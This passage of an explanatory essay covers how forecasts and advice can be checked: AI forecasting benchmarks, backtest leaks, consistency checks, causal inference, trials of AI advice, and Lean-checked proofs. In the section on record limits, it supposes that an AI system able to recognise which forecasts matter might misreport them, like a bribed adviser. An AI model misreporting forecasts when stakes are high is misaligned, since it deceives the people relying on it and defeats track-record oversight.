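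The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points still matter. It also cites a *Financial Times* comparison in which an AI system only matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, but this evidence is weaker because there were fewer than 20 decisions in that period.

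Good Judgment also complains that the systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* what copying would score on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
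|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submitted the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a copier. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price was significantly better than 442 of them. After allowing for the lucky results expected among so many entries, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Cassi's rank is still some evidence that its system adds information to the price it is given, as the superforecasters did.

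Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus use fresh human forecasts and hide them from the bots. In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
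|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots narrowed far too much between 2025 and 2026 for chance in the selection of questions to explain it. It is less certain that the teams are now equal. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so the professionals might still have had a modest advantage. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

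### Winners and gamblers

AI systems have also won open contests. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also mentions an AI developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of betting. People hear about such records because they are extreme. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, we would expect about one to get all ten right. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, accordingly treats tournament wins as weaker evidence than strict head-to-head tests.

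Contests also undermine the incentive to forecast honestly that proper scores create. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system can gain by gambling. Suppose every question in a contest depends on an election that could go either way. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each question and is sure of a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers as if one candidate were certain to win will score 0 or 1, with equal probability. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler finishes first half the time. If two gamblers back different candidates, one of them is certain to beat the honest forecaster.

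### Leaks from the future

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a system on past questions as if it did not know the answers. Paleka and colleagues found several ways these tests, called backtests, reveal the answers to the system.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest included a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by the time of the test, and a system could infer that answer from the test's date without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

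Questions written afterwards from news reports have the opposite problem, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have asked beforehand. Even crude programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set right by exploiting such patterns.

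Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", allowing only pages from before 2020, and got results about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carried the wrong date, and the search engine's ranking may have reflected later events.

A language model may also remember an outcome instead of predicting it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers models that economists use to interpret central-bank statements. A model trained on commentary from 2022 doesn't have to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation is about to rise. One could compare forecasts made with and without the suspect model, but economic series are too short for the comparison to be conclusive. Developers publish the date a model's training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues treat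 it as a guideline and suggest leaving a margin of a few months. For these reasons, Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept backtests as conclusive evidence that any bot has matched the superforecasters. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

### Catching errors before anything happens

Forecasts can also contradict each other, which a reader can spot immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions that any set of probabilities must meet, including these four.

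| Check | Condition | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and of not-A add up to 100%. | Rain 60%, no rain 50% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same answer. | In a two-person race, Smith wins 40%, Jones loses 55% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more probable than B. | A ban by 2030 20%, a ban by 2035 15% |
| And/or | The probabilities of A and of B add up to those of "both" and "at least one". | A 50%, B 40%, both 10%, at least one 60% |

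A bet shows that these failures are real errors. Someone who believed the first pair of forecasts would think it fair to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't. Buying both would cost them £1.10 and return exactly £1, whatever the weather.

This is the closest forecasting comes to a kernel's check. Anyone can confirm the mistake from the two numbers with a little arithmetic, without trusting the forecaster or waiting for 2035. But like a kernel's check, it tests only how the statements fit together. It shows that at least one of the forecasts is wrong but not which. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes all four checks, as does one whose probabilities are consistent with each other but badly wrong about the world.

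### Where records run out

Checking forecasts of rare events takes a very long record. Suppose an engineer says that dams of a certain type have a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and the true figure is 0.2%. By the earlier formula, we would need to observe about 10,000 dam-years to tell the difference. Engineers may have that much data on ordinary dams, but nobody has a comparable record for nuclear war.

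Forecasts of distant events are hard to check because we have to wait for the outcome. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that most of the questions that had been settled on the benchmark were those with the shortest horizons. Short-range results also may not show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts in particular fields, about threats to humanity over the coming decades. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, so their records were of very little help in choosing between their long-term forecasts. If a forecast is about what would follow from a decision, and nobody makes that decision, it can't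 be checked even by waiting.

A good record in one field may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems that year. The OpenAI and Anthropic results followed within months. One surprise can't refute a 5% forecast, but the article adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts reply that these errors are connected and should count as one large mistake. If so, the record is too short to show whether the forecasters' methods are unsuited to the subject.

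Finally, a record is evidence about the next forecast only if the forecaster makes it the same way as the earlier ones. Suppose a city pays an adviser £100 × (1 − Brier score) for each forecast. The adviser believes a bridge has a 10% chance of failing its inspection but reports 1%. This lie costs the adviser (0.10 − 0.01)² × £100, or 81 pence, on average. A contractor who wants the bridge to stay open could offer more. A thousand honest forecasts about traffic and rainfall would not show that the adviser would take a bribe, and an AI system that could recognise when a forecast mattered might behave the same way. The city could mix test questions with real ones so that the adviser couldn't tell which forecasts would affect a decision, but a question about closing a bridge is hard to disguise.

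## Can advice be checked when only one option is tried?

Advice to take a job in another city implies two forecasts, one about life after moving and one about life after staying. The person will either move or stay, so only one forecast can be checked against what happens. The same is true of each recommendation, even if an adviser makes thousands.

Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y(u, t) for the result if person u gets a treatment t, and Y(u, c) for the result if the same person gets an alternative c. Here t could be following the advice and c ignoring it. The effect on that person is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Nobody can observe both results for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The unobserved result is the counterfactual outcome. van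 Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one after a new kind of surgery. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors will never learn that she would have died three years sooner with surgery.

People often avoid the problem by assuming that nothing relevant changes between two attempts. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes they have seen both outcomes for the same room. Holland points out that nobody can test this assumption, though it works well for switches and laboratory equipment. The assumption is much less plausible for a person who moves to another city, dislikes it and moves back, because their old job may no longer be available.

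### Harmful advice that looks good

Suppose an adviser tells four shopkeepers to borrow money and expand. The table gives the monthly profit, in pounds, that each would make if they followed the advice and if they didn't. A real observer could see only one of the two figures for each shopkeeper.

| Shopkeeper | Profit if they follow the advice | Profit if they ignore it | Effect | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
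| Ada | 800 | 1,000 | −200 | Follow |
| Ben | 900 | 800 | +100 | Follow |
| Cora | 200 | 400 | −200 | Ignore |
| Dan | 100 | 200 | −100 | Ignore |
| Average | 500 | 600 | −100 | |

An observer sees monthly profits of £800 and £900 for the two shopkeepers who followed the advice, and £400 and £200 for the two who ignored it. The averages are £850 and £300, so the advice appears to add £550 a month, but it actually reduces profits by £100 on average. Ada and Ben could afford to borrow because they had bigger businesses to begin with. Adding thousands of similar shopkeepers would not correct the error and would make the observer more confident in the £550 estimate.

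Companies sometimes advertise their advice with comparisons of this kind. London Loves Business' *Whop launches Economic Intelligence* reports that sales grew by 31.8% among businesses that used automated recommendations from Whop, an online business platform, and by 3.9% among those that didn't. It is unclear how Whop formed the two groups. If businesses chose whether to use the recommendations, those already growing may have been the most eager to try them.

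### Why scoring rules do not solve the problem

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if somebody can eventually score them. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager sets up a decision market, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each developer and the manager pays each expert according to how much their revision improves the score. But the manager can score only the forecast for the developer who gets the job.

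Suppose the current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, B gets the job, A's forecast is never scored, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that B's chance is only 65%, A gets the job, and correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns the expert (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, on average under the Brier score. The lie benefits the expert but leads the manager to hire the developer who is less likely to finish on time.

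Chen and colleagues proved that a payment rule can make honest reporting an expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. If one option had no chance, two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment as each other for any given report, so no payment rule could give both of them a reason to report what they believe.

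A manager who is willing to draw lots can remove the expert's incentive to lie. The manager gives the favoured developer a 90% chance of the job and the other a 10% chance, then divides the expert's score by the chance that the chosen developer had. If A has a 10% chance, the expert's score of 0.01 for A becomes 0.1 when A gets the job, so it still averages 0.01. If a lie about B raised A's chance to 90%, the average would again be 0.01. The lie therefore gains the expert nothing on A's forecast, and the false figure for B loses the expert money on average.

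To keep the forecasts honest, the manager has to hire the worse developer one time in ten. If the two developers' chances of finishing on time are 70% and 80%, this lowers the overall chance from 80% to 79%. Hiring the worse developer less often means multiplying some scores by a larger number. At 1 in 1,000, the manager has to multiply them by 1,000, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues also doubt that any manager would go through with it, because hiring the slower developer once the forecasts are in is "not credible behavior". The problem would be more serious in a hospital, where drawing lots would give one patient in ten the treatment its experts thought worse.

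There are ways to avoid drawing lots, but they have their own conditions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers experts who all report at once without seeing one another's reports. None of them can be sure which option the reports will favour, and under certain conditions this uncertainty can replace the lottery. A manager could also ask a single expert to name the best developer and pay the expert a bonus if the project finishes on time. The expert's best choice is then the developer they think most likely to succeed, but the manager never learns how the others would have done. All these schemes assume that the expert has no other interest in the decision. Boutilier observes that an expert who does have one usually has a reason to misreport.

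### Randomized trials and reweighted records

Random choice is also the standard way to measure the effect of advice. Suppose two of the four shopkeepers had been chosen at random to follow it. Depending on which of the six possible pairs was chosen, the advice would appear to change profits by between −£750 and +£550, but the average over all six pairs is −£100, the true average effect. With thousands of shopkeepers, the apparent effect from a single random choice would almost certainly be close to the true average. This method, which Holland calls the statistical solution, estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one person.

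Records of past decisions can sometimes replace a trial, if we know how likely each person was to follow the advice. We divide each follower's result by that probability, add up the answers and divide by the number of people in the records, including those who ignored the advice:

average if everyone followed = (1/n) × sum over followers of (result ÷ probability of following)

Suppose there are 200 shopkeepers, half with businesses like Ada's and Ben's and half with businesses like Cora's and Dan's. The larger businesses follow the advice 80% of the time and the smaller ones 20%.

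| Group | Number | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, followed | 80 | 850 |
| Larger, ignored | 20 | 900 |
| Smaller, followed | 20 | 150 |
| Smaller, ignored | 80 | 300 |

A simple comparison gives £710 for those who followed the advice and £420 for those who ignored it. Reweighting gives:

- Everyone follows: (80 × 850 ÷ 0.8 + 20 × 150 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 200 = 500
- Everyone ignores: (20 × 900 ÷ 0.2 + 80 × 300 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 200 = 600

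This recovers the true effect of −£100. Each small business that followed the advice counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar businesses that did not follow it.

As in a decision market, every option needs a positive probability of being chosen. If no small business had ever followed the advice, no weighting could supply the missing results. Small probabilities also make the estimate erratic, since a business that followed the advice despite having only a 1% chance of doing so counts a hundred times. The greatest difficulty is that records seldom include the probabilities, so analysts estimate them from other recorded data. If ambitious owners were more likely to follow the advice and nobody recorded ambition, the weights will be wrong. A trial avoids this problem because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

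### Trials of AI advice

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya over five months. The experiment randomly assigned some owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, according to PYMNTS's *Turning to AI for Business Advice Has Mixed Results, Experts Say*. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they carried out. A reviewer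 who read only the assistant's answers would therefore probably have missed the harm.

The largest trials took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see what warnings those clinicians would have received, but not how they would have responded. OpenAI funded this study and employed some of its authors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a follow-up trial in 16 clinics and has no authors from OpenAI.

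| | 2025 study | Follow-up trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Experts' ratings of the notes | With the tool, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | With the tool, 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan |
| Patients' results | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

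Neither difference in patients' results was statistically significant. In the follow-up trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Adjustment mattered because the share of patients in the tool group differed between clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison can mislead, as it did with the shopkeepers.

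Experts rated the care as better, but patients did not clearly recover more often. Two weeks may be too short for the benefit to appear. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more meaningful measures, but they are so rare in these clinics that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

In the newest trial, published on 13 November 2026, Hwang assigned 45 people on dialysis in South Korea to a chatbot that used their own medical details, a general chatbot or standard care (*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in…*). After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the general one. The difference from standard care was not significant, and only 14 patients per group completed the trial. The measure also doesn't show whether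 the advice was good, because a patient satisfied with bad advice could report the same result.

Some researchers get around not knowing how the untried option would have turned out by deciding the right answers in advance. In a University of Oxford experiment described in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios for which doctors had already chosen the right course of action. Chatbots working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people using search engines or other ordinary sources. The experiment tested agreement with the doctors, not whether anyone recovered. The models it used are also now old, and OpenAI told reporters that it had since retired the one it supplied, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

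We can check even less when a study has no comparison group. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that when Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 real patients before their appointments, the supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is useful evidence about safety, but it doesn't show whether the patients were better off.

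### Averages and individuals

All the randomized trials tested a policy of giving people access to an adviser rather than a single recommendation. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's illness. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but nobody can observe the same visit without the tool, and the averages from the Penda trials can't show whether she is right.

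Even a perfect trial can't show how advice affected each person. Suppose 60% of patients recover with an adviser's help and 50% without it. The advice may have helped 10% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% and harmed 40%, with the remaining 10% recovering either way. Both cases would produce the same trial results. Dividing people into groups, as Otis and colleagues did, narrows the possibilities but still gives only the average effect within each group.

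### Decisions that trials cannot reach

Some decisions happen only once. A country deciding whether to adopt its neighbours' currency can't try both options at the same time. Analysts can compare it with a similar country that decided differently, but they have to assume that the two would otherwise have fared alike. If an adviser works on many unusual decisions, researchers could in principle test the advice by choosing at random which clients receive it, but they would still need a common measure of success for a merger, a divorce and a change of career.

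Other effects take too long to observe. Someone who gets pension advice at 22 may not know whether it was good until 90. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study that simulated those years instead. Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice, gave the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, and turned the answers into decisions about saving and investing. The AI systems generally gave sensible advice, although they adjusted spending poorly after a change in income. A simulation can run the same life twice with different advice, which removes the fundamental problem of seeing the result of only one option. But the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions about wages, taxes and markets, and "sensible" here largely means close to what standard economic theory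 recommends.

Advice can also change the goals by which people judge it. Holland defines an effect "as measured by Y", so someone must choose Y, the result that matters. Suppose a lawyer asks whether to become a teacher. If she stays in law, she will come to care more about money and will rate law 8 out of 10 and teaching 5. If she becomes a teacher, she will come to care more about her pupils and will rate law 4 and teaching 7. Either choice will look right to her afterwards. Even someone who could watch both lives would not know which advice was better without first deciding whether to use her ratings as a lawyer or as a teacher. An adviser whose reputation depends on clients' later satisfaction could also do well by changing what clients want.

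### Examining the reasons

Advisers can reply that people can examine the reasons for advice without waiting for results. Someone who recommends the job in another city might say that rents there are £300 a month lower, that the new employer will raise salaries within two years, and that the present employer will close its local office. The client can look up the rents today. The salary prediction can be scored if the client moves, and probably even if they don't. The local office will close or stay open whatever the client decides. Many predictions about a rejected option can still be checked, as long as the client's choice doesn't affect them, and an adviser who makes enough of them builds a track record.

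This makes bad advice easier to catch, but an adviser can still choose safe predictions and leave out anything that counts against the recommendation. The stated reasons may not be the ones that led to it. Better reasoning may also fail to produce visibly better results, as in the Nairobi clinics. And nobody can look up how the client's two possible lives compare. Even if the rents are lower, the salaries rise and the old office closes, the client might still have been happier staying.

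## What is gained by proving only the formal part of an argument?

A client who has confirmed that rents are lower in the other city still has to judge whether the adviser's reasons, taken together, justify moving. If the adviser wrote the reasons as premises and the recommendation as a conclusion, a kernel could check whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the premises are true. How much this helps depends on how often conclusions don't follow from their premises, and on what people do with a list of premises.

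### Closed and open systems

Mathematics is a closed system in that mathematicians settle the axioms in advance, and nothing they learn later can undo a valid proof from them. Claims about the world belong to an open system, where new evidence can always arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who has seen 1,000 swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. The observations may make this conclusion likely, but one black swan would refute it.

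We can turn the argument into a valid deduction by adding the premise that all swans are the same colour. The deduction then needs only one of the 1,000 observations, and the other 999 become evidence for the new premise. A kernel would accept the deduction even after somebody found a black swan, because the conclusion would still follow from the premises. Formalizing an argument therefore shows which premise new evidence counts against, but it doesn't protect the conclusion from that evidence.

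The axioms of mathematics also leave some questions unanswered. In 1931 Kurt Gödel considered systems whose axioms are true, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list. For any such system, he constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, then G would be false, but true axioms can't prove anything false. So G has no proof, which makes it true, and the system can't disprove a true sentence. Adding G as an axiom settles G, but the enlarged system has a new sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove.

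Some questions that mathematicians had asked for other reasons turned out to be undecidable too. According to the continuum hypothesis, every infinite collection of real numbers is either the same size as the natural numbers or the same size as all the real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove this, and Paul Cohen used forcing to show that they can't prove it. Lean's logic with its three usual axioms doesn't decide it either. Mathematicians who want an answer have to add an axiom, and they often argue for it by pointing to its consequences, much as scientists argue for a theory. Their existing proofs still hold whichever axiom they add, because those proofs use only the old ones.

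### A policy argument in five premises

Suppose a councillor argues that children learn more when they have had breakfast, so the city should provide free breakfasts at school. To have the argument checked, the councillor might begin with two premises:

1. A child who eats breakfast on a school day learns more than the same child would have learned without it.
2. If the city adopts the plan, every child will eat breakfast.

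The councillor wants to derive that some children will learn more if the city adopts the plan, but this doesn't follow. In a city where every child already eats breakfast at home, both premises could be true and nobody would learn any more than before. The argument needs another premise:

3. Some children now go to school without breakfast.

It still doesn't follow that the city should adopt the plan, because none of the premises mentions what the city should do. The councillor could add that the city should adopt any plan that helps some children learn more, but that would commit the city to hiring a private tutor for a single child at any price. A more careful version takes two premises:

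4. The city should adopt a plan if it helps some children learn more and the city has no better use for the money.
5. The city has no better use for the money.

The derivation now works. Some child who currently goes without breakfast would eat it under the plan and therefore learn more. Since the city has no better use for the money, it should adopt the plan.

An opponent could have accepted both of the councillor's original claims and still rejected the plan, either because they thought nearly every child already had breakfast or because they would rather spend the money on teachers. A survey could settle whether children are going without breakfast. Comparing the plan with everything else the city could buy is much harder, and what the city should do for its children is partly a question of values.

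Anyone could check this derivation without a kernel, but the councillor benefited from having to write down every premise. A kernel can't supply missing premises, while a sympathetic listener would have supplied them without noticing.

### How doubt about premises adds up

A simple theorem limits how much doubt the premises of a valid argument can pass on to its conclusion. It is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. Writing u for uncertainty, the theorem for a valid argument with n premises is:

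u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n)

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

Suppose the councillor is 90% sure of each of the five premises about breakfast. The five 10% uncertainties add up to 50%, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% probable.

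| Number of premises | Each 90% probable | Each 99% probable | Each 99.9% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | No guarantee | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 90% |

The guarantee is for the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. If the five premises are independent, they are all true with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they are either all true or all false, that probability is 90%. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, free breakfasts might be worth paying for even if they don't help anyone learn, because they let parents get to work earlier.

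Adams and Levine connect the theorem with a puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. From the 1,000 premises that each ticket will lose, it follows that no ticket will win, which is false. The premises' uncertainties add up to 100%, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee that the conclusion is probable. Adams and Levine point out that when each premise is nearly certain, it takes many premises to produce such a result.

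Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study a related problem. Even if we know the exact probability of every premise, we can often work out only a range for the conclusion's probability, and the range tends to widen as we add premises. Suppose there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 90% chance that the organisers will cancel a match if it rains. We don't know what they will do if it stays dry, so the probability that they cancel could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. If there is also a 90% chance of strong wind, and the 90% chance of cancelling applies only if there is both rain and wind, the range becomes 72% to 92%.

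The theorem holds however many steps separate the premises from the conclusion. The risk of a wrong step normally grows with the length of an argument. A kernel removes that risk, leaving only doubts about the premises, the kernel and the formal statement. It is therefore most useful for a long derivation from a few well-supported premises, and less useful for a typical policy argument, which takes a few short steps from many doubtful premises.

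The list also helps people decide what to investigate. If the councillor could raise confidence in one of the five premises from 90% to 99%, the guarantee would rise from 50% to 59%.

### An error in a physics paper

The Standard Model of particle physics includes one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, has two. Physicists require the model's potential energy to be stable, meaning that it can't fall without limit. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues gave a condition for stability in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, which became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, tried to add the result to a Lean physics library. He expected a routine exercise but found that the 2006 paper's main theorem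 was false.

The paper writes the potential as

V = r × J₂(k) + r² × J₄(k)

where r measures the overall strength of the fields and can be any number from 0 upwards. The vector k has three components and a length of at most 1, and it describes how the two fields compare with each other. Maniatis and colleagues claimed that the potential is stable exactly when every k meets one of two conditions: J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is zero and J₂(k) is not negative.

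For any single k, this stops V from falling without limit. But the lowest value may differ from one k to another, and there may be no limit to how low it goes across all k. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂(k) is k₂ and J₄(k) is (1 − k₁)². When k₂ is negative, the lowest value of V is −k₂² / (4(1 − k₁)²).

| k₁ | k₂ | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.25 |
| 0.96 | −0.28 | −12.25 |
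| 0.9998 | −0.02 | about −2,500 |

J₄(k) is zero only when k₁ is 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂(k) is zero and the 2006 condition holds. The condition also holds for every other k, because J₄(k) is positive. Yet we can make V as low as we like by choosing k₁ close enough to 1. Maniatis and colleagues had shown that V has a lower limit for each k, but stability requires a single limit that works for every k.

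Maniatis and colleagues have since added the missing condition to their paper, and they thank Tooby-Smith for pointing it out. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith doesn't expect it to change many later results.

This is about the best case for checking only the formal part of an argument. The model predicts five Higgs particles, and only experiments can show whether they exist. But the mistake was in the reasoning, so nobody had to settle that question to find it or agree on the correction. Tooby-Smith had seen no sign in the literature that anyone had noticed the mistake in 20 years.

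### Assumptions in chemistry

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, formalized two theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. They found some assumptions that the usual derivations leave out. Langmuir's 1918 theory, for example, involves dividing by quantities such as the concentration of empty sites on the surface. Bobbin and colleagues could not rearrange the equations in Lean until they had added premises stating that certain quantities aren't zero.

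They had more trouble with the BET theory of 1938, which allows molecules to pile up in layers and takes its name from Brunauer, Emmett and Teller. In this theory, the amount of gas on the surface is proportional to

Cx ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − x + Cx)]

where x is proportional to the pressure and C is a constant that depends on the gas and the surface. The formula goes to infinity when x is 1. Brunauer and colleagues reasoned that the amount of gas must also go to infinity at the saturation pressure, where the gas begins to condense, so x must be 1 at that pressure.

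This works only if the formula goes to infinity at a single positive pressure. It does when C is 2, but when C is ½ the second bracket becomes 1 − x/2, so the formula also goes to infinity when x is 2. We then can't tell from the argument which of the two is the saturation pressure. Bobbin and colleagues point out that the original reasoning requires C to be at least 1. They couldn't derive the step in Lean, partly because its library lacked some of the mathematics, so they added it as a premise.

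When one of the researchers who formally proved the BET equation described the proof to an experimentalist who works on adsorption, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The experimentalist was right that real surfaces often don't behave as the theory assumes. The proof shows only that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the equation. Fetzer made the same point about proofs about computer programs.

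### Gödel's argument for God

Gödel also tried to prove that God exists. In a manuscript from 1970, he takes "positive property" as an undefined term, calls a being God-like if it has every positive property, and argues that such a being necessarily exists. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to study the manuscript. They explain why its axioms and definitions contradict each other. The contradiction needs three of the axioms:

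- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other property is positive too.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.

It also needs two definitions. A property is an essence of a being if it necessarily implies every property the being has. A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

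Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself trivially implies every other property, which makes it an essence of every being. If any being had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself. So nothing can have necessary existence, which means that necessary existence also trivially implies every property. But necessary existence is positive, so every property and its negation must be positive, which contradicts the first axiom.

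Gödel's axioms contradict each other because his definition doesn't require a being to have its own essences. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that the contradiction went unnoticed from the early 1970s until 2013, when an automatic prover called Leo-II found it. The logician Dana Scott, who had seen Gödel's notes, had included the missing requirement in his own version without realising that Gödel's was inconsistent. *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list post by Benzmueller (2022), quotes the mathematician Timothy Chow, who calls the problem "a minor, fixable bug". This seems fair, because once the requirement was added, a program found a small imaginary world in which all the axioms hold, which shows that they no longer contradict each other.

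The repaired axioms still have a surprising consequence: everything true is necessarily true. If it rained in London today, then it could not have stayed dry. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed this consequence, but anyone who finds it absurd has to reject at least one of the axioms. Adams's theorem also works in reverse, so if someone thinks the consequence has only a 5% chance of being true, their uncertainties about the premises must add up to at least 95%.

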